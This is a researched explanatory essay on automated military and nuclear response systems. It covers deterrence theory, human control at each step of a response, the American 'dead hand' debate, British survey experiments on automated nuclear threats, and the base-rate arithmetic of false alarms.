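# Automated Military Response Systems: Deterrence, Escalation and the Choice Between Central and Dispersed Control

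## What deterrence, stability and automatic response mean

An automated response system is a military system that, once someone has switched it on, detects an attack and responds without a further human decision. Navies already rely on small ones, such as guns on warships that find and shoot at incoming missiles faster than a crew could. Since the Cold War, strategists have also considered much larger ones, including systems that would carry out nuclear retaliation after an enemy had destroyed the government. Can such a system discourage an attack? And how does the danger of escalation differ between weapons controlled by one central command and many separate units that respond on their own?

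No states have ever fought a fully automated strategic exchange, so the evidence comes from theory, Cold War history, wargames, survey experiments, and calculations that illustrate a mechanism without measuring anything. The basic concepts come from theory, much of which strategists developed for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s and have since extended to conventional forces.

### Deterrence and escalation

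*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) quotes the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who define deterrence as convincing an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Deterrence therefore depends on what the opponent believes, so an automatic retaliation system deters nobody if the other side has never heard of it, however well it works.

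Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, as when a government warns that it will answer a nuclear strike on its capital with a strike on the attacker's capital. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, as when a base has so many interceptors that a rocket barrage would achieve little. Automation can serve either purpose, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. A defensive system that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack wastes an interceptor, whereas a system that launches a nuclear missile in response to the same error may start a war.

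Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the other side will carry out its threat. A threat of nuclear war over fishing rights has almost none, however large the arsenal behind it. Credibility is harder to establish when protecting an ally (extended deterrence) than when protecting one's own territory (direct deterrence), since the attacker may doubt that anyone would risk ruin for another country. Sacks takes two remedies from the political scientist James Fearon. Leaders can tie their hands by staking their political standing on a response, or they can sink costs by paying in advance to station forces where the attack would fall. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin, and a Soviet invasion would have had to go through it. An openly announced switch to automatic operation looks like a new way of tying hands, because it takes the decision away from people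 who might lose their nerve.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A missile submarine at sea, for example, still has its weapons after every silo at home has been destroyed. But surviving weapons are of little use if the forces holding them cannot receive an order to fire. Strategists call an attack that removes the leadership, or cuts its links to its forces, a decapitation. A government that fears one can adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an attack, before it lands. It can also adopt predelegation, which means authorizing subordinates or machines in advance to use weapons. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies lists both among the changes states may make if they come to fear for their nuclear forces, and treats both as possible new sources of instability.

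Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Two states with hidden submarines have it, but they would not if each relied on bombers parked on one open airfield, because whoever struck first would destroy the other's whole force. Strategic stability is a broader term for a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. The *Introduction* rejects the assumption that leaders act rationally, citing research in behavioural psychology that stress and short deadlines push them towards mental shortcuts. If that is right, a balance that looks stable in theory may fail in a real crisis. This could be a reason either to automate the response, removing the frightened leader from the process, or to give that leader more time.

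Escalation can also be accidental, beginning with an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction. A well-known near miss occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a bear set off an intruder alert at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread through the region, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

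Inadvertent escalation begins when one side deliberately does something that the other finds more threatening than intended. For example, an air force might blind an enemy satellite to win a conventional battle. If the enemy also uses that satellite to watch for nuclear launches, it may well conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, notes that the major powers run conventional and nuclear forces over the same warning and communication links for economy and convenience, an overlap that James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls "entanglement". Better sensors and more testing can reduce accidents, but they do much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

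### The steps of a response

People or machines responding to an attack must *sense* a signal, *classify* it (as a missile, an airliner or a sensor fault, for example), *decide* whether and how to respond, *act*, and at some point *stop*. Military writers call this sequence a loop and describe the human role by its place in it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each response. A human on the loop can only stop a response, and a human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop one. People usually apply these labels to a whole weapon, but each step can have its own.

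| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | An operator checks each signal before passing it on | Signals flow automatically; an operator can cut off a bad sensor | Signals flow with nobody watching |
| Classify | A person must confirm that the object is a missile | Software attaches the label; a person can overrule it | The label goes straight to the next step |
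| Decide | A person must approve the response | Software selects a response; a person can veto it in the time left | A rule or model settles the matter |
| Act | A person fires | The weapon fires; a person can break in | The weapon fires and nobody can intervene |
| Stop | Firing ends unless a person renews the approval | Firing goes on until a person halts it or the program ends | Only the program, or an empty magazine, ends it |

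The American nuclear warning system automates some steps of this chain more than others. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes it as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the information and assessing the threat. Engineers are now automating more of the classify step. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to estimate whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other proposals are to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or to check sensor readings for odd patterns that point to a broken instrument.

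This kind of software can correctly identify a missile without determining whether its launch is a test, an error or the opening of a war. Agahi argues that telling these apart requires an understanding of the political and military situation that AI systems may lack. Evidence that a system reliably recognises missiles is therefore not evidence that it reliably recognises attacks.

Stopping gets less attention than the other steps and probably deserves more. A gun can stop firing instantly, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight, so for nuclear forces the useful part of the stop step comes before launch. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. That definition covers both stopping a system and having the information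 to know when to stop it.

The information may not always be available. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a Pentagon weapon or tool that uses AI for jobs such as identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. This is a warning sign, but not a reliable measure of how common the problem is, because the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects and some were at an early stage.

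A human in the loop has the formal power to approve a response, but may also have less control than the phrase suggests. That person usually sees a label that software has put on a screen and has little time to question it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, can make approval a formality. Whether the person can use their power depends on the time available, their training and what the screen shows.

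American military planning already uses all three positions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story from June 2026, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved that April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as systems in which "a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously.

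### Fixed rules and learned models

That assurance was about AI, but many automatic weapons run on fixed rules and contain no AI in the modern sense. An engineer specifies a condition, such as an object closing on the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height, and the weapon fires when that condition is met. In Sacks's main scenario, programmers have coded the unmanned vessels of a naval blockade to engage any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. Anyone with access to the code can read such a rule in advance, and a defender can announce it to the enemy. But the rule doesn't account for anything its author left out, so a lifeboat inside the set distance would meet the condition just as a destroyer would.

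Developers train a learned model on many examples instead of writing its condition by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples, after which it can label new cases. Learned models handle clutter and variety far better than hand-written conditions do. However, engineers can seldom trace how a model arrived at a particular output, which makes it hard to predict what it will do outside the conditions of its training. Nuclear crises have also provided very few training examples. Developers would have to add data from simulations and wargames, and the *Introduction* counts this as an additional source of error.

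Many designs combine learned models with fixed rules. A learned model may do the classifying while fixed rules limit how the weapon is used. Klare, for example, describes software that sets where an autonomous weapon may operate, which types of target it may engage and under what circumstances. Whether a system learns is separate from how automatic it is. A naval mine is fully automatic but learns nothing, while a very capable model may only advise an officer, who then makes the decision.

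### How automated, and under whose authority

The degree to which a response is automated is a separate question from who or what has the authority to start and stop it. People often confuse the two, perhaps because films tend to put automatic weapons under one giant computer. The control architecture is the arrangement that determines who or what may start, carry out and stop a response. Under centralised command, one authority, human or machine, decides for all units, while dispersed autonomy allows separate units to decide to respond on their own.

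Both automated and human control can be central or dispersed. A single computer that gathers all the radar data and orders all the launchers to fire is automated and central. A minefield is automated and dispersed, because each mine is triggered separately. A president who alone may order a nuclear strike is a central human authority. Battery commanders with standing permission to return fire whenever shells land near them are human and dispersed, and in practice they may be harder to restrain than a well-built machine that can be reliably switched off.

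Different parts of a system can also control when firing starts and when it stops. A navy could let each drone open fire based on its own sensors while headquarters keeps the power to call off the whole fleet by radio. This arrangement disperses control over opening fire but keeps control over stopping central, as long as the radio works.

The word "command" can easily mislead, because a force can have one headquarters for purchasing and training and still send out drones that fire without anyone's approval. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a plan to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by October 1, 2027. The deadlines in the memo concern career fields, powers to buy equipment and the choice of a commander.

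### What exists now

The most mature automated response systems are short-range defences against missiles and rockets. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since the 1980s, can search, track and fire automatically while sailors stand by to halt it. A land-based version has guarded bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells. The Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers has several modes, from manual to automatic, so a captain can change how much the crew controls as the threat changes. These weapons mostly shoot at unmanned targets, and if they deter at all, they do so by denial.

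Drones are a more mixed group. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and follows a fixed rule, diving on radars that start transmitting without a human approving the individual target. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that lock on to a target a human operator has picked and finish the attack if jamming cuts the link. Klare wrote in 2023 that every branch of the US military, and the forces of the other major powers, were developing autonomous combat systems and in some cases fielding them. These systems can't be counted precisely, partly because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

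The American rules are also under revision. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a human in the loop for every shot. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days of June 5, 2026, and yearly reviews after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) told the defence secretary in a letter that he worried about a hasty revision, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text curtailed human judgement or compressed testing.

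No government has publicly confirmed having a system that launches nuclear weapons without any human involvement, but this doesn't rule one out, because governments closely guard the details of nuclear command. The best-known precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system, could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator under certain conditions, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, so a person was still involved. In 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Armageddon on Autopilot* discussed automated launch as something a country like Russia could adopt.

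## Automatic retaliation as a threat

A government that threatens nuclear retaliation may have no good reason to carry out its threat when the time comes. Suppose a rival has just destroyed the country's capital and most of its missile bases. The surviving leader can order a strike in return, but this will not revive the dead, and it will probably provoke a second wave of missiles against the cities still standing. The threat was meant to prevent the attack and has already failed. A leader who thinks only about what happens next may well decide not to retaliate, and an attacker who foresees this has less to fear than the size of the arsenal suggests.

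Political scientists disagree about how much this weakens nuclear threats in practice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on their owner's territory, but the value of nuclear threats for other purposes is disputed. Sceptics such as Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who combined statistics with case studies, find little evidence that nuclear weapons help with anything except self-defence, because few people believe a threat to start a nuclear war for offensive gain. Promises to defend allies are also hard to believe, though less so. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of that article, recall the French president Charles de Gaulle asking whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

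### Giving up the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). One of his answers was that a party to a dispute can gain by destroying its own freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who watched the bridge burn knows the army will fight. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver saw the wheel go and doesn't suspect there is a spare.

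Schelling's other answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. One wants something from the other and threatens to jump off the mountain. The other has little reason to believe the threat, since the jump would kill them both. But the first climber can move closer to the edge or take one foot off the rock, and then either of them might die even though neither chose to jump. The other climber may give in to end the risk. Nuclear rivals can do something similar by putting forces on high alert, which makes an unwanted war more likely for both sides. Schelling called this a competition in risk taking, which depends more on nerve than on strength.

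An automated response system could work in either of these ways. If it fires reliably once nuclear weapons have exploded on home soil, it commits its owner to retaliating. If its triggers are vague or its software is known to be unreliable, it deters more by making the enemy worry about a launch that nobody wants.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea of binding oneself to its extreme. He imagined a device that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer and a network of sensors. If the computer registered a set number of nuclear explosions over the United States, it would set the device off. Kahn compared this "doomsday machine" with a list of qualities that a deterrent ought to have. It was frightening, its response was almost inevitable, and any enemy could understand it. But he judged it unacceptable because nobody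 could control it, and a single fault or one enemy who misjudged the threat would kill everybody. Kahn was not proposing that anyone build the machine. He used it to argue against judging a deterrent only by how much it frightens people.

In practice, governments have used weaker measures that leave the final decision to a person. An officer with predelegated authority still has to decide to fire, as does a president who has made a public threat or put missiles on hair-trigger alert. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation goes further, because a computer will not hold back from a ruinous launch unless someone programs it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

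People still make choices about an automated system, but they make them earlier. Somebody has to design it, switch it on and, if there is an override, leave it alone. Making the choice earlier makes the commitment possible. A leader who switches the system on during a crisis expects that it will probably never fire, and loses nothing if the threat works. After an attack, the same leader would be choosing between a catastrophe and a worse one. The earlier choice may still be hard. Schwartz and Horowitz think many leaders would be reluctant to give up personal control. A leader too cautious to retaliate may also be too cautious to switch the system on.

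### How likely does retaliation have to be?

A short calculation shows how much a more certain response is worth. Let B be what the attacker gains if nobody punishes the attack, let C be what the attacker loses if somebody does, and let q be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. Count staying at home as zero. The attacker then expects, on average,

(1 − q) × B − q × C

from attacking. The threat deters when this comes to less than zero, which happens when q × (B + C) is greater than B, or

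q > B / (B + C)

Suppose an attacker gains 1 from an unpunished attack and loses 20 from a punished one. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1/21, or about 4.8%, so an attacker who puts it at 5% should not attack. The threshold is about 1% for a loss of 100 and 50% for a loss of 1.

So when the punishment would be far worse than the prize is worth, even a fairly unlikely retaliation is enough to deter. Automation therefore adds deterrence almost only where q would otherwise be near zero. Raising q from 1% to 95% would make an ineffective threat effective, but raising it from 50% to 95% would change nothing in this example, because a 50% chance of losing 20 would already deter the attacker.

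A threat to retaliate might not be carried out in two very different situations. One is decapitation, where the victim might want to retaliate but have no working chain of command. The other is a threat so out of proportion that no sensible leader would carry it out, such as a nuclear launch over a border skirmish. In the second situation, automation removes the human reluctance that would have prevented a pointless war.

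These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured B or C for a real government. The formula also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting. If a regime expects to fall unless it acts, and so loses 5 by waiting, the threshold in the example rises from 4.8% to about 29%. A machine that sometimes fires when nobody has attacked also raises the threshold, because restraint no longer guarantees safety. Leaders under pressure may not weigh average outcomes at all.

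### Proving that the machine is on

For an automatic threat to deter, the target must know that the system exists and think that it is switched on and that nobody will switch it off after an attack. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed Kahn's idea, shows what can happen when the target does not know about the system. The Soviet doomsday machine in the film is already running, but Moscow has not yet announced it, so it fails to deter a rogue American general's attack and goes off anyway.

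A government can make many military commitments visible. The Soviet Union could see the American brigade in West Berlin, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Software is much harder to observe. From above, a command bunker looks the same whether its program is ready to launch by itself or is waiting for an officer to turn a key. The owner could invite foreign engineers to read the code, but they could not know that the same code was still running the next morning, and an operator can change a setting in seconds. A demonstration can show that the system works, but not that it has been left on.

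Revealing how the system works is also dangerous for its owner. An enemy who has read the code knows which sensors matter and which conditions trigger a launch, and can look for ways to deceive or disable the system. A government that wants its system to survive an attack therefore has good reason to hide the evidence that would make its threat credible.

Irrevocability is even harder to prove, because a government must show that no override exists. Its rivals know that any prudent government would want a hidden way to stop a mistaken launch. With an override, an attacker can again hope that the surviving leader will cancel the retaliation for fear of another wave of missiles.

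Schwartz and Horowitz suggest some partial remedies. A government could stage a test, make public statements that would embarrass it if they proved false, or send private messages to its opponent. It might also avoid some of the damage to its reputation by staying vague on purpose, as Washington does about whether it would defend Taiwan. They expect the credibility of a claim to depend on the stakes, the country's technical skill and how much risk its leader seems willing to take. A claim to have automated a launch over a minor dispute would be harder to believe than the same claim from a government fighting for survival. Their argument requires only that the target think there is some chance the claim is true.

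The formula gives an idea of how small that chance could be. Let s be the probability, in the attacker's mind, that the machine is on. Suppose the attacker also thinks that the machine would retaliate 95% of the time and that human leaders would do so 1% of the time. The overall chance of retaliation is then

q = s × 0.95 + (1 − s) × 0.01

Setting this equal to the threshold gives the belief needed to deter. All the figures are invented for the example.

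| Cost of a punished attack (gain from an unpunished one = 1) | Chance of retaliation needed | Belief that the machine is on needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | None: the human threat is just enough |

If retaliation would mean a loss of 20, an attacker who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the machine is real should hold back. This makes bluffing attractive. A government can easily announce a machine while secretly leaving a human in charge, which gives it the deterrent effect without the risk that a machine will fire by mistake.

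Its rivals can follow the same reasoning, so they will discount such announcements, possibly so much that the announcements no longer deter them. A government that really has switched on a system will then sound just like one that is bluffing. If an enemy disbelieves it and attacks, the system launches and both sides get the war it was supposed to prevent. Bluffing by some governments therefore makes real systems more dangerous as well as less useful.

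### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for such a system appears in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, first published by the website War on the Rocks. Both had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. They were concerned about what they call "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles later cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched ones to about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact, according to a RAND engineer they quote. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with hardly any warning, and an enemy could aim them first at the command system itself.

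In those minutes the United States has to detect the attack, decide on a response and direct its forces. Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options before turning to automation. The first was to build forces that could survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in fixed silos. The country would then have to accept many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded. The second was a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call antithetical to American values. The third was to place missiles close to rivals, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to negotiate. They see the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles as a product of similar pressure, but note that one unwilling nuclear power could wreck such an agreement.

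Their fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to answer various attacks. The system would then detect an attack, pick the best-fitting approved response and direct the launch. Lowther and McGiffin distinguish this from the Soviet Perimeter system because the American one would assess the incoming attack and choose the response itself. They concede that a narrow system would be easier to build than one that learns, since nobody can train a computer on repeated nuclear wars as programmers trained one on repeated games of Go. They also concede that artificial intelligence is no panacea, and say that getting the country to face the problem matters more to them than which option it picks.

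About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin added detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would review possible enemy first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice made in calmer times. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response. Several algorithms of different design would check the data at each step, and a human would have to step in if their results differed. Lowther and McGiffin admit that presidents might refuse to choose in advance, but point out that under the present arrangement a president has less than ten minutes to decide and takes no part in the exercises that rehearse the decision.

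Lowther and McGiffin suggest that in a crisis the president could switch the system from manual to automatic and inform the adversary. This is almost exactly Schelling's steering wheel. But they do not explain how Moscow or Beijing could check that the change had been made. The system could presumably be switched back to manual, so the announcement would also have to persuade the adversary that no one would do that.

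Lowther and McGiffin's main argument also differs from Schelling's because it is mostly about whether a leader would be able to retaliate, not whether the leader would want to. The chance of retaliation is roughly the chance that the leader would give the order multiplied by the chance that the order would get out in time. In the example with a threshold of 4.8%, if the leader would give the order nine times out of ten, the chance of getting it out would have to fall below about 5% before the threat stopped working. The case for automation therefore depends on an enemy who expects to silence the American command system almost completely, or who has much more to gain, or less to lose, than the example assumes. This requirement is demanding but not absurd, because a first strike that destroyed most American weapons would itself reduce the damage the enemy would suffer from retaliation.

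In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied that Russia's new weapons came close to being able to prevent American retaliation. He argued that the Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives a president more time. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon can threaten ports, but it cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base, far inland in Nebraska, and would struggle to get close to Washington. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are a real danger to the capital, but they have been one for decades. In his view, the new weapons were meant to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had said. He added that whatever happened on land, the United States would always have missile submarines at sea.

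O'Brien had a second objection that would hold even if the threat had grown. A Go program always has the exact position of every stone, but a nuclear command system in a crisis would have unreliable information, because an enemy would feed its sensors false data beforehand and destroy some of them once fighting began. Humans would struggle in such conditions, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better. He wanted computers to help analysts connect pieces of intelligence, but not to be used in launch decisions. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a known warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not put them together until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that made the connection sooner would have been very valuable.

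He also listed cheaper ways to protect retaliation. The United States could build more mobile command posts and backup communications, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, or give its submarine captains a "letter of last resort", a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions for use if the government has ceased to exist. Such a letter makes retaliation after decapitation more likely and still leaves a person to read it and act. It does much of what Lowther and McGiffin's machine would do against the danger that worries them most. It does less against a sudden attack on missiles in silos, because those missiles would have to launch before the enemy's warheads landed.

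Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had turned the proposal into a straw man. He wrote that automation had been one of four options and that the provocative title was meant to attract readers. He disputed the claim that the new weapons changed little. He also objected that people expect a machine to be perfect but tolerate stress, groupthink and bias in humans. Nuclear safety had always relied on layers of checks, he argued, and a system using artificial intelligence would need them too. This is a fair reply to critics who worry about a machine's errors but ignore a president's. It does not settle whether enough checks would fit into six minutes, and checks that can halt a launch also give an attacker reason to hope that the launch will not happen.

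The Pentagon showed little enthusiasm for automating retaliation. According to Klare's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's centre for artificial intelligence, described himself as one of the technology's strongest supporters. But when he was asked in September 2019 about the claim that America needed a dead hand, he answered, "No. We do not." In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the department said it would always keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, a commitment that War on the Rocks calls unequivocal. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Britain, France and China have also made some public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. Outsiders can verify these promises no better than a claim to have automated retaliation, for the same reasons.

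### Three survey experiments

No government has openly made an automated nuclear threat, so there is no historical record of how people respond to one. Schwartz and Horowitz instead described a hypothetical automated threat to people in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

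Respondents read one of two versions of this threat. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, a computer would make the final decision, and Russian artificial intelligence would launch a weapon as soon as early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The agencies confirm that the order has been given and that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing it, which measures whether the threat works.

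The experimenters recruited 800 British adults in September 2023 through the survey company Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more opposed to crossing the line, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version, so automation strengthened opposition much more than it changed the overall balance of opinion.

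Respondents also rated the chance of an accidental launch, one that would happen even if NATO respected the line, more than 13 points higher in the automated version. That risk might discourage a government from automating its threat, but it might also push the target to back down before an accident happens.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to provoke a political backlash, with greater fear of Russia, more support for military spending and less support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference on any of these measures. They suspect there was little room for a difference because any explicit nuclear threat already pushed fear very high and support for disarmament very low.

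A survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024 left out the sentences about who would make the final decision. The original wording had ruled out an override, which a real system might well have. The credibility and accident results held up. The effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Automation thus made the threat more believable even when the text did not state that a computer would make the final decision, although readers may have assumed it.

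In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the revised versions to 117 Members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Automation did not significantly change their estimates of the chance of nuclear use (about 39% either way) or of an accident. But support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
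|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up about 12 points | Up | No significant change |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up about 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The main numbers are the same in the 2025 preprint and the version that *International Organization* published in January 2026. The evidence for the MPs' result is slightly weaker in the published version, where the probability of seeing a nine-point drop by chance if automation had no effect is about 2%, compared with about 1% in the preprint. The preprint also includes the exact estimates behind the MPs' "about 39 percent", which are 38.5% for the ordinary threat and 39.1% for the automated one. The estimates for accidents are 26.3% and 28.2%, respectively.

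All respondents also read about a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. The preprint discusses responses to this warning at more length than the published article, which moves them to a footnote and an appendix. In the 2023 survey, 35% of people thought a nuclear strike more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Among MPs, the average estimate was 34.3% after the vague warning, so nearly all of the rise to 39.1% came from making the threat explicit rather than from automating it. A government that wants people to believe its nuclear threats may therefore gain more from making them explicit than from automating them.

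The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. Their estimate of the chance of nuclear use didn't change, so under the formula for q their support for crossing the line shouldn't have changed either. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have preferred to avoid a disaster whose risk they couldn't gauge. Or they may have felt that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Neither explanation depends on the machine being more likely to fire. If the second is right, automation works by making it politically easier for the target to back down, which is quite different from what Schelling had in mind.

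A third possibility is that the shift arose by chance, since nine points in a group of 117 is a net change of ten or eleven people. MPs who read both versions, one after the other, could also see what the researchers were comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this seldom distorts answers much, but the nine-point shift needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

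### From a questionnaire to a crisis

The researchers assigned the versions at random in the public surveys, so they can be fairly confident that the wording caused the differences. But the versions differ in more than who decides. The automated one mentions artificial intelligence, which many people associate with films about the end of the world, and it includes an additional confirmation that Russia has switched something on. Some respondents may have been reacting to the extra preparation or to the strangeness of the idea. A version in which Putin handed the decision to a junior officer would have helped separate these effects, but the experiments did not include one.

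A survey also can't recreate a crisis. Respondents answered alone, with no advisers or allies to consult and no consequences if they were wrong. Public opinion still matters, because politicians pay attention to it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. But a handful of ministers and officials with access to intelligence would decide whether to defend Estonia, and the average MP is not a nuclear expert.

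The scenario also removes the difficulty of proving that the machine is on. Both versions include confirmation from intelligence agencies, which the researchers added to compare the two threats in a strong form. A real target would probably have a contested intelligence report and a statement from a government with strong reasons to exaggerate. The surveys therefore measure the effect of an automated threat that respondents have been told is real. The effect could be much smaller if people had to judge that for themselves, and Schwartz and Horowitz name this as a subject for further research.

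The threat in these experiments also supported aggression, since Russia had invaded a neighbour and was using the machine to keep NATO from helping. In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz contrast this with the Soviet dead hand, which they call fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation for an American first strike. Their hypothetical system would launch a nuclear weapon in response to conventional missiles and aircraft, so Russia would be the first to use one. A human threat to do that is hard to believe, so under the formula automation can add the most credibility there. It can add less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own cities, which is far more believable to begin with. The surveys did not test that kind of threat, though it is the one that Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to automate.

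## False alarms and mistaken triggers

In those surveys, the British public thought an accidental launch was more likely when a computer controlled the weapons. This fear has some mathematical basis, because an automated response system acts on alarms, and when real attacks are very rare, most alarms may be false even if the sensors are excellent.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a country faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of nuclear attack each year. Its warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm about once in a thousand years. Most people would probably trust such a system. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

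Now imagine a million such years. There would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. There would also be about 1,000 false alarms. So out of roughly 1,100 alarms, only 99 would be real, or 9%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

The alarm raises the probability that an attack has occurred from 0.01% to 9%, but the odds are still about ten to one that nobody has attacked. Detecting every attack would increase that probability only to 9.1%, while reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 years would increase it to about 50%.

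The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 100 and the sensors work as before, the same alarm is real about 91% of the time. A machine that responds only to the alarm will respond the same way in a calm year and a crisis year. People can take the political situation into account, but they may misjudge it, and a government that wrongly believes an attack is near will also believe a false alarm.

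One remedy is to require a second sensor to confirm the alarm. The United States calls this "dual phenomenology", which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes as confirming a possible attack by two independent methods, such as satellites and ground-based radars. If the second sensor is as good as the first and fully independent, about 99% of alarms raised by both sensors are real. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, that share drops to about 49%.

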